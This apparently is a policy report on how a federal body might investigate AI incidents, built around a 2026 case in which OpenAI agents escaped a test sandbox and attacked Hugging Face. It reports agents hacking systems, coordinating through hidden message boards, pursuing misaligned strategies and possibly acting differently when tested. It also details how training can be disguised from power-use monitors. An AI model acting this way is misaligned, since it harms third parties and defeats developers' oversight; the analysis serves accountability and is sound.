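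The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a legal promise that reporting will not by itself expose the reporter to penalties. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from an AI policy institute, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a financial incentive for a voluntary scheme, in which developers would pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI is more cautious and suggests pilot schemes.

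Within weeks, the federal approach to incident reporting went from warning developers to proposing limits on liability. In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but it named no penalties. According to RMF24, it also expected developers to compensate those harmed and cooperate fully with law enforcement. At a White House meeting on 12 November, the force instead urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. According to a Bloomberg report carried in Arabic by Shorouk News, an unnamed official said the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, because the agencies' old standards for taking action might deter them from sharing information.

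Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the same policy differently. It says the task force wants regulators to spare companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI overwhelmed their defences. In the Hugging Face case, this version would protect Hugging Face, while Bloomberg's would protect OpenAI. The task force's own wording fits Geller's version better, since it refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". If Geller's version is right, the policy gives developers little new reason to disclose what their own agents did. In either version, the policy is a recommendation to federal agencies and does not bind courts, state attorneys general or people who sue for damages.

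On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make those who build or operate AI agents criminally and civilly liable when the agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters can point to a gap in existing law, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to do it. Moran's bill encourages companies to report in good faith but also lets the government pass the reports to law enforcement.

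Critics object that immunity shields negligence. A careless company could report promptly and escape the consequences, leaving its victims to pay for the harm and its competitors with less reason to spend money on precautions. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC opposes a Senate proposal to limit technology companies' liability, which it considers badly timed while AI is making data less secure. EPIC isn't writing specifically about incident reports, but the same concern applies to them. For example, OpenAI's staff saw a security alert in June and let the test continue. If that decision was negligent, a broad safe harbor could protect the company simply because it later described the decision to the government.

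A narrower promise avoids much of this. The law could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself, as Congress already does with NTSB accident reports in suits for damages. They could still prove the same facts from other evidence, so victims would keep their claims. The law could also withhold protection from companies that report late, destroy records or knowingly break a rule. But a narrow promise reassures companies less, and nobody has tested how much reassurance developers need. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a good deal in 2026 without any safe harbor, though often late and under pressure.

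Aviation has the longest experience with such a bargain. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish them, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, though not a finding that the violation occurred. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. These exclusions answer much of the negligence objection, because the most serious cases go to the NTSB and the courts.

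The aviation reporting system depends on conditions that AI development mostly lacks. An anonymous report from one of thousands of pilots reveals little about its author, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of a test or a model may be enough to identify the company. The aviation system also protects individuals who fear losing their licences, whereas most AI proposals protect corporations that fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

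A system closer to NASA's would take reports from individual engineers. At OpenAI, the staff who saw the early warnings in May and June could have reported them without waiting for their managers to decide whether the warnings amounted to an incident. An employer might still guess who had filed a report, so the system would need protection against retaliation as well as confidentiality. But it would give the government a second source on events that a developer has not noticed, has misjudged or would prefer not to disclose.

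## How a federal investigator would run a case

In a September 2026 Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They argued that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and examine OpenAI's conduct. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length.

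Under the proposal, the investigator could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff to examine the AI systems involved, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the proposal calls for a similar system for AI. Developers would get some protection in return. An investigation could open only on a clear trigger and would be limited to the incident. The law would shield certain confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that companies don't face duplicate inquiries.

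The proposal addresses a gap in state laws, which require developers to report incidents but don't settle what investigation follows. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also identifies this gap. In remarks published by LawAI, the institute's own site, Arnold also calls for mandatory reporting.

Arnold and Llerena model their investigator on the NTSB. Chapter 11 of title 49 of the U.S. Code details the NTSB's powers, many of which would carry over to AI with changes.

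### Opening a case

Federal law requires most NTSB investigations. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority* section and the next section, the board must investigate every civil aircraft accident and any railroad accident that kills someone or causes substantial property damage. It can also investigate other transport accidents that are catastrophic or involve a recurring problem.

A duty to investigate makes it harder to press the agency to leave a powerful company alone. But a trigger based on deaths or damage would have the same weakness as the state reporting laws. An AI statute could instead require an inquiry whenever an agent breaks into someone else's systems or takes control of its developer's systems. The clause on recurring problems is worth copying too, because a behaviour that looks trivial in one test may matter a great deal if it appears in hundreds.

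Limiting the investigation to the incident is harder. OpenAI's choice of dates prevented the METR team from examining earlier message boards. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that other researchers later found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, dating back to May. Two OpenAI researchers said at the Black Hat security conference that the models had started hacking the company's internal systems during training, according to Gravestein (2026). An investigator confined to five days in July would miss all of this. A better limit would let investigators examine anything that may have contributed to the incident, whenever it happened.

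Once the NTSB opens a case, its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies, except in marine cases. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives it the first right to the wreckage. Other agencies keep their legal authority to investigate and can take part in the NTSB's fact-finding, but not in its decision on probable cause. If the attorney general concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that the accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead, though the NTSB can continue its own work.

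For AI, this rule would usually leave the safety investigator in charge, since in most breakouts no person intended the attack. But at the start, an attack by a runaway agent can look the same as one by a criminal using an agent. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement. The FBI might therefore lead until someone traces the attack to a developer's test, and Congress would need to provide for a handover from the FBI to the safety investigator.

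The NTSB also has priority only over other federal agencies. Gravestein reports that fifteen attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the hack. Unless Congress restricted the states as well, a developer could still face many inquiries at once.

### Securing and rerunning the evidence

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team to the site, where it sets up a command post, usually in a hotel. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets investigators enter the property and inspect related records, including electronic ones. Its *Administrative* section lets them hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft risks up to ten years in prison. But the U.S. Code caps the civil penalty for breaking the preservation rules at $1,000 a day, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

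In 2024 Congress gave the NTSB the power to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorded data, the information needed to interpret it, and design data for the board's own simulations. An AI investigator with the same power could demand the agents' transcripts, the software for reading them, the model's weights, its instructions, the test environment and the automated scorer's code. The NTSB also has sole authority to decide how to conduct a test, who performs it and who watches. Giving an AI investigator similar authority would stop a developer from controlling the experiments on its own model.

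Those experiments could be better than any possible with a crashed aircraft, because investigators can copy a model exactly and rerun it as often as they like. They could restore the weights and the sandbox, replace Hugging Face with a dummy site, and change one condition at a time. If agents attacked the dummy site in 60 of 100 runs with impossible tasks but in only 5 of 100 with solvable ones, that would be strong evidence that the impossible tasks contributed to the attack. Investigators could then rerun the impossible tasks without the message board to see how much communication between agents mattered.

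A rerun would not reproduce the original event, though. Model output is partly random, so reruns would show how often a behaviour occurs, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Recreating the Hugging Face attack would mean running hundreds of agents that had already escaped once. The investigator would need a stronger sandbox than OpenAI's, and probably independent experts to check it before the first run.

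### Working with the developer

The NTSB relies heavily on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organisations with useful expertise to join the fact-finding. After an airliner crash, these usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions. Their experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. According to NTSB guidance (2024), the investigators and parties meet every evening to discuss progress, and they exclude journalists, lawyers and the parties' press officers from these meetings.

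NTSB's *The Party System* explains how the board limits the companies' influence. The board decides who may join an investigation, except for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has a place by law. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy, and the NTSB puts these reports in a public file called the docket. The parties cannot help write the analysis, but they can submit their own proposed findings, which are also public. Board members then debate the final report at a public meeting.

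An AI investigator would need this arrangement at least as much, because often only a developer's engineers know how its training system works. In the Hugging Face case, the parties could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the companies whose services the agents used. But some of the NTSB's safeguards would be weaker. AI engineers mostly lack unions like those in aviation, which give employees a voice separate from management's. Rival developers would have the expertise to challenge OpenAI's account, but OpenAI would not want them to see its methods.

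A federal investigator would also find it harder to separate fact-finding from analysis in an AI incident than in a plane crash. Reading a flight recorder takes expertise, but the altitude it shows is a fact. Deciding whether an AI agent meant to deceive someone is already an interpretation, so the investigator should not leave that judgment to the developer's staff or models.

The investigator would also need to test what modern AI can extract from a file before releasing it in the public docket. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that the NTSB temporarily took down the public files for all its investigations in May 2026. The law forbids the agency to release cockpit recordings, but it had published images of the sound frequencies in one. A man with no knowledge of audio used AI to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes.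 An AI investigator could make a similar mistake by publishing logs that seem harmless but allow a rival to reconstruct a training method, or an attacker to copy a break-in.

### Keeping findings out of damages suits

NTSB accident reports cannot be used in damages suits, so the board's conclusion about the cause does not decide who pays. If it did, a manufacturer would have a strong reason to send litigators to the investigation instead of engineers, and victims' lawyers would want seats too. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* describes the inquiries as fact-finding proceedings that have no opposing parties and do not determine liability or blame. Their findings also have not gone through the cross-examination a court would expect.

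Courts enforce the rule. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Victims can still use the underlying facts, because the ban applies only to the board's report on the cause, which federal rules define separately from the investigators' factual report (Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions*, 2010).

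The same division would work well for AI. But the ban covers only lawsuits for damages, so a developer's staff could still worry about criminal cases or penalties from a regulator.

### Finding the cause

The NTSB needs to establish only a "probable cause", which is often a human decision or a flaw in how people organised their work. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. But the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It also lists the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing cause.

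An investigator may never be able to say what inside an AI model made it join an attack. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and researchers cannot yet reliably trace a complex decision to particular ones. The model's written reasoning offers clues but may be incomplete or misleading.

Causes outside the model are easier to establish. Investigators can find out what behaviour training rewarded, whether the tasks were possible, which gaps the sandbox had and who let the test continue after an alert. Developers can also change these things. A finding that OpenAI gave highly persistent agents impossible tasks with weak isolation would be useful even if nobody could explain the model's internal workings.

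However, a finding limited to these causes could miss a problem that recurs under different conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better sandboxes would address the security problem, but the misaligned strategies also call for changes to training, and an investigator would need reruns to check whether those changes worked.

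### Recommendations without enforcement

When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and either adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. Any refusal must include reasons, and the NTSB publishes the reply.

This has worked fairly well. The NTSB reports that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, though in aviation the figures were 17 and 8. It also counted 356 safety improvements that its work prompted without a formal recommendation. However, the 82% is based on the agency's own judgments and excludes recommendations that are still open, which numbered 1,143 in September 2025, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

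An AI investigator shouldn't expect the same success. About 40% of the recommendations that the NTSB issued in fiscal year 2025 went to the federal government, which can turn them into rules for a whole industry. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. Congress could require developers to answer recommendations publicly within 90 days, and a refusal would attract attention because there are so few developers. But a company could still refuse if it believed that following a recommendation would put it behind its competitors.

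The lack of a regulator matters most when the failing system is still in use. If the NTSB finds a dangerous defect in an aircraft, the FAA can ground every plane of that type. A model may be running in thousands of places at once, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already public. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, its chief executive was in Washington to press for a fast rollout of the company's latest model. An investigator modelled strictly on the NTSB could have objected to the rollout but not stopped it.

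### Slow inquiries and fast models

NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for an investigation. The Alaska Airlines case took almost 18 months, and the inquiry into the container ship Dali, which brought down a Baltimore bridge in March 2024, took nearly 20. NTSB's *DRAFT FY 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) sets a goal of reducing the average time to deliver safety findings by the end of fiscal year 2028.

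On the NTSB's usual timetable, a final report on the July 2026 attack would appear between July 2027 and July 2028. CBS News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing more advanced models less than two months after the attack became public. By the time the report came out, the models it described would probably have been replaced several times.

The NTSB sometimes issues urgent recommendations before its final report. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Thirty-seven days later, investigators issued urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from planes, and the secretary of transportation acted on them immediately. The full inquiry ended about a year after the crash. An AI investigator could likewise publish the basic facts and any urgent warnings within weeks, then take longer to determine the cause. The METR team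 produced its report in about a month, though its early drafts had serious gaps.

Conclusions about a developer's practices would remain useful after the model was gone, because the developer could also give impossible tasks to a new model, and its staff could ignore the same kind of alert. Conclusions about one model's tendencies would lose value sooner, unless investigators could repeat the experiment on its successors.

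### An industry without settled standards

The main objection to copying the NTSB is that aviation investigators can compare a failed part with an agreed engineering standard and read flight recorders that airlines have to install, while AI developers have no common standard for a secure sandbox or a safe level of persistence, and each keeps its own kind of logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told CBS News that the world does not yet know how to build such agents safely. An investigator might therefore establish what happened but struggle to say what a competent developer should have done.

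Supporters can reply that investigation helped to create aviation's standards. In 1926, Congress first told the Commerce Department to investigate the causes of air accidents, about three decades before flight recorders became compulsory on large airliners. The NTSB says that many safety features in today's vehicles began as its recommendations, though it says so in a budget request, where it has reason to stress its achievements. The 1926 law also told the department to license pilots and certify aircraft, so it is hard to separate the effect of investigation from that of regulation.

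The NTSB's recent work on driving software is better evidence. In February and March 2024, two Fords using the company's BlueCruise system drove into stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered away. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the investigators faulted the drivers' reliance on automation, Ford's implementation and gaps in federal rules. They also found that the system for detecting distracted drivers had missed glances away from the road. No federal rule required such systems to record crash data, so the NTSB recommended stronger rules on reporting it.

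Ford pointed out that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures. That is a fair defence of the equipment, but the case also shows that investigators can identify a dangerous design without finding a broken part or a breach of an existing standard. An AI investigator could do the same. But the Ford inquiry took about two years, and its recommendations will change little unless Ford and the regulators act on them.

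A shortage of cases would be a more lasting problem than a shortage of standards. The NTSB has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States since 1967, enough to recognise when a new crash resembles an old one. Frontier developers had disclosed only dozens of incidents by autumn 2026, so an AI investigator would have to learn more from near misses. It would need developers to record these in a form that can be compared across companies, so its first useful recommendations might well be about how to keep logs.

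## Which body should investigate

Congress could give an accident investigator's powers to a new board, an existing agency or a private group. The choice affects how soon the investigator could open its first case and how easily it could compel evidence, understand a model, stay independent of regulators and developers, and publish its findings. The options that could start soonest mostly lack legal power or independence, while a new board could have both but might take years to set up.

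### A law written for collapsed buildings

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, already has most of an accident investigator's powers, but only for buildings. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, salvage yards recycled much of the steel before engineers could examine it. In May 2002 investigators told a House committee that bureaucratic confusion and tight restrictions on information had hindered their work, according to Building Design+Construction's *Congress hears findings, but more answers sought*. Five months later the president signed the *National Construction Safety Team Act*. NIST says the drafters modelled the Act's investigative powers on the NTSB's.

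The director of NIST can set up a team when a building failure has killed many people or could have done so, and should try to deploy it within 48 hours. Each team must include at least one NIST employee as well as outside experts, who may come from companies, universities or professional bodies. Team members can enter the site, inspect records, test materials and take evidence away. The director can issue subpoenas and hear witnesses under oath. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce it.

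The investigation has priority over other federal inquiries and, under the current U.S. Code, over civil suits. It gives way to NTSB investigations and, if the attorney general suspects a crime, to law enforcement. NIST has to brief the public regularly, and the team must publish a report within 90 days of finishing its work. NIST then promotes the recommendations, but it cannot require anyone to adopt them.

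Much of this would suit AI. A team could include METR's researchers as federal contractors, who would then no longer need a developer's invitation. NIST could withhold information that might endanger the public, such as the details of an unpatched software flaw. The trigger already covers some near misses, but only those that could have killed many people.

The law has led to influential reports, but only a few, and some have taken many years. NIST (2013), a summary last updated in March 2026, lists five investigations. The World Trade Center inquiry prompted changes, including an extra stairway in very tall buildings, to the International Building Code, the model for most American building rules. NIST published its final report on the twin towers in 2005 and finished its report on a third tower, Building 7, in 2008. In March 2026 it was still investigating the effects of Hurricane Maria,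 which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, and the 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment block.

The director also has wide discretion over whether to investigate. NIST first sends experts to collect initial information, and the director then decides whether to order a full investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021). The law came with no new money, so each inquiry competes with NIST's other work for funds. NIST also seems not to have used its subpoena power in the early cases, so there is little evidence of how well that power would work against an unwilling company.

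A unit inside CAISI would start with people who already test frontier models. But CAISI depends on developers voluntarily giving it early access, and a company under investigation might be less willing to share its next model. The investigators might also have to ask why CAISI's own tests had missed a dangerous behaviour. A separate NIST team that borrowed CAISI's experts would reduce these conflicts.

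It would not remove political control. NIST's director answers to the commerce secretary, who this year invited two White House officials to help run CAISSI. The duty to publish within 90 days offers some protection, but the 90 days begin only when the investigation ends, and the law sets no deadline for ending it.

### The Chemical Safety Board

A separate board avoids most of these conflicts. The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. Under the statute reproduced in its *Legislative Authority*, the president appoints the board's five members for their technical qualifications, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Members can be removed for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

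The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulate chemical plants. Congress made the Chemical Safety Board independent of both, and no other agency or executive branch official may direct its work, according to the board. It cannot fine anyone, but it can open a case even if a company broke no rule, so it can conclude that the rules were too weak.

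Its powers resemble those of the building teams. According to Lion's *Know Your Safety Agency*, it can subpoena witnesses and records, take sworn testimony and enter any property where a release has killed or seriously injured someone or caused substantial damage. Investigators interview workers and managers, examine maintenance records and operating procedures, and sometimes send samples to independent laboratories. They then analyze what they have gathered for several months before drafting their findings.

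The board's best-known case is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. The immediate cause was an overfilled tower, but the board traced the accident to cost-cutting and poor safety oversight by BP's managers. The oil industry's standards body later issued guidance on worker fatigue and on where to place temporary buildings, as the board had recommended. A similar inquiry could establish why OpenAI's staff let the June test continue after an alert. The board says its work saves lives and saves industry millions of dollars, but that is its own estimate, and prevented accidents are hard to count.

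The board has often depended on a reluctant regulator to carry out its recommendations. In 2006 it urged OSHA to write a comprehensive standard on combustible dust, which had caused a series of fatal explosions. OSHA started work on one in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

Companies have also contested the board's authority. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply with some of the board's subpoenas and argued that it had no jurisdiction over the accident. A federal appeals court sided with the board in 2014, and the board finished its report in 2016. Frontier developers also have the money to litigate, so an AI statute would have to define the investigator's jurisdiction precisely, including over incidents confined to a developer's own network.

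Congress created the board in 1990, but it did not begin operations until January 1998, and it has only about 40 employees, according to J. J. Keller. A new AI board need not take as long, but it would still need appointments, confirmations, money and staff before it could open a case.

### What the Federal Trade Commission is looking for

An existing enforcement agency could start investigating at once, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a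 declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company by early November.

The FTC has demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, which an accident investigator would also want. But it has also demanded marketing materials and privacy policies, which could show that a company misled its customers but not why hundreds of agents joined an attack. The FTC is gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit, so it needs to show that a company broke the law. An accident investigator would put more effort into rerunning the test and finding out which changes would have prevented the attack.

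The FTC's legal standard also narrows what it looks for. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued in a 2024 dissent that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Engineers might learn a great deal from a near miss that the FTC could not act on because no consumer was injured.

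Ferguson took a position on a central technical question before the inquiry became public. On 25 September he said that audit trails showed AI systems carrying out the instructions they had received, and he rejected the idea that they break loose with desires of their own, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Although this view makes it simpler to hold developers responsible, it is hard to reconcile with the METR team's finding that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The FTC could win a case without resolving that conflict, but a safety investigator would have to resolve it before recommending changes to training.

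State attorneys general have also opened investigations into possible violations. In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's has subpoenaed the company too, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Such inquiries can get victims a remedy, but they can discourage candour among developers' staff. The FTC's inquiry also covers METR, Infobae reports, and outside experts may hesitate to study the next incident if doing so could draw them into a federal case.

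The FTC also has a power that comes closer to an accident inquiry. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, and it can publish the results. In September 2025 it used this power to ask Meta and other companies how they protect children who use their AI products, according to Mintz's *FTC Inquires AI Companies on Safeguards for Children* (2025). A similar study of control incidents would need no new law. But the FTC has little experience of examining frontier models, and developers would know that the agency questioning them could later sue them.

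### Senator Hawley's 16 questions

Congressional committees can subpoena companies and publish what they learn, but whether they do depends largely on what interests the chair. In November 2025, House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's dealings with foreign governments on rules that Jordan thought could restrict Americans' speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers sent letters rather than subpoenas.

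Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation in September. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that his letter asked Altman 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October. Hawley called OpenAI's failure to act more drastically on early warnings "reckless" and complained that its report left out important details. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he also wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. These made up much of the evidence that the METR team had no mandate to examine. But The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that the letter was not a subpoena.

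The main public result so far is a single hearing, on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard from METR's president and other experts, and debated liability and competition with China. They did not agree on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). By early December, no answer from OpenAI to the 16 questions and no subpoena from Hawley appeared to be public.

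House Democrats did get a reply, but not the evidence they wanted. They wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and it answered on 31 August, largely by pointing to reports and presentations that were already public. It did not release the agents' logs. A follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office (2026) lists what was still unanswered, including:

- how often models had reached the internet without permission
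- whether OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as reports alleged
- how it had classified the models under its own safety framework
- what had become of the stolen credentials and data

Greg Casar's party was in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. In a separate letter, he and 18 colleagues urged the Speaker to call AI chief executives to testify, Common Dreams reported. Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Casar's party will then be able to compel what it has so far requested, and Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Committees are useful for putting pressure on companies and deciding what the law should be, but they have few technical staff, and an investigation can end when an election changes the chair.

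### Expert panels and private investigators

The president could create a review panel of officials and company experts within weeks, without a new law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 and the Trump administration disbanded in 2025, was such a panel. It had no subpoena power, but companies sometimes cooperated. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into the networks of several federal agencies, even though the executive order that created the board required it to start there.

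Conflicts of interest would be worse in AI than in cybersecurity, which has enough companies that a panel can usually find experts with no stake in a case. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of the people best able to interpret the evidence work for the developer under investigation or one of its rivals.

A private body with a federal mandate could draw on the same expertise with fewer conflicts of interest. One precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can demand records from brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Congress could appoint METR or a new nonprofit and have a federal official issue subpoenas on its behalf. As an existing group, METR could start quickly, but it also evaluates models for the companies it would investigate, and it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face inquiry. A mandate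 should therefore come with public funding and strict limits on such gifts. Even then, a group that relied on one government contract might become reluctant to criticise the officials who renew it.

### Would a new investigator duplicate existing ones?

Opponents of a new body can point to the number of inquiries already under way. The FTC, several states and at least four groups of federal lawmakers have questioned OpenAI. An advocacy group has also sued it under California's computer-access law, Liu reports. Every inquiry takes time from engineers who could be fixing the problem. Ferguson has said the United States should use its existing legal tools. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair practices may already provide some ways to hold developers accountable, though he would prefer clearer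 legislation.

Arnold and Llerena reply that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Events since July support this claim. CAISSI can test models but cannot compel evidence. The FTC and the states can compel evidence but are looking for violations, and the committees have not used their subpoena power. Almost five months after the attack, none of these inquiries appears to have published an account of its causes. The most detailed account still comes from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

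But a new investigator would add to the burden unless other agencies relied on its work. Congress could give the investigator priority over those agencies and also let them use its factual records instead of collecting the same evidence again.

The most practical course is probably to start investigations inside NIST and move them to an independent board later. Congress could extend the 2002 law to AI incidents, require NIST to investigate serious ones, and fund outside experts. Teams could then start work within months while the government set up the board. The temporary arrangement could become permanent, so the statute should set a date for the transfer.

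| Host | Power to compel | Technical skill | Independence | Ability to publish | Speed of creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New independent board | Strong, if Congress grants it | Must recruit from scratch | Strongest | Congress can require public reports | Slow; the Chemical Safety Board took more than seven years |
| Unit inside NIST or CAISSI | None for AI today; the 2002 law is a ready model | Good at testing models, less experienced at investigating AI incidents | Not a regulator, but under the commerce secretary and reliant on developers' goodwill | Good under the 2002 law, but with no deadline for finishing | Months after a new law |
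| Panel of officials and company experts | None without a new law | High | Weak, since members may work for the developer or its rivals | Depends on the administration | Weeks |
| Existing enforcement agency | Strong | Limited for frontier models | Separate from developers, but also the prosecutor | Mostly through lawsuits and settlements; the FTC can also publish studies | Already under way |
| Congressional committee | Strong, if the chair uses it | Limited; relies on witnesses | Free of regulators, but partisan | Very good | Immediate, but an election can end the inquiry |
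| Private body under federal mandate | Only with government backing | High | Depends on its funding and its other work for developers | Good, if the mandate guarantees it | Months for an existing group, once Congress acts |

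## What can be measured while a model is being trained

Real-time monitoring can prevent harm only if an outsider can see something worth acting on during a run. The easiest signals to collect independently, such as a data centre's power use, show that a large run is under way but reveal almost nothing about the model. Signals about the model's behaviour come from the developer's own systems, expose more of the developer's secrets and take more skill to interpret.

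| Signal | What an observer would collect | How often | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chip activity | Readings from a building's electricity meter, a probe on a chip's power cable or the chip's own counters | From about once a second to millions of times a second | Few from a building's meter, more from a fast probe |
| Total computation | Number of chips, hours of use and speed, or the model's size and the amount of training data | Daily totals are enough | The model's scale and the developer's spending |
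| Training curves and test results | Error rates and scores, plus tests of saved copies of the model | Curves after every update; tests every few hours or days | The efficiency of the training method, unreleased abilities, and the weights if the observer runs the tests |
| Agents' transcripts and network activity | Actions, written reasoning and connections to other machines | Continuously | Training tasks, scoring methods, internal code and reasoning that rivals could copy |

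### Power and chip activity

In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute for a fraction of a second and then exchange their results. Power use rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this cycle. The cycle's length drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. The paper therefore used the Viterbi tracker, a technique from sonar that finds the most likely path of a drifting tone.

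In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with the meter taking only two readings a second. It raised false alarms in 1% of cases where the building was mainly running finished models for users. A developer could try to hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this method concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the tracker still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way took 93% to 267% more computation.

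These results come from simulated power data, not a working data centre. The tracker also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from the use of a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For three of them, the software caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even without earlier examples of that disguise. The fourth hid small updates among long stretches of ordinary use, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. An extra rule based on the brief dip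 in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%.

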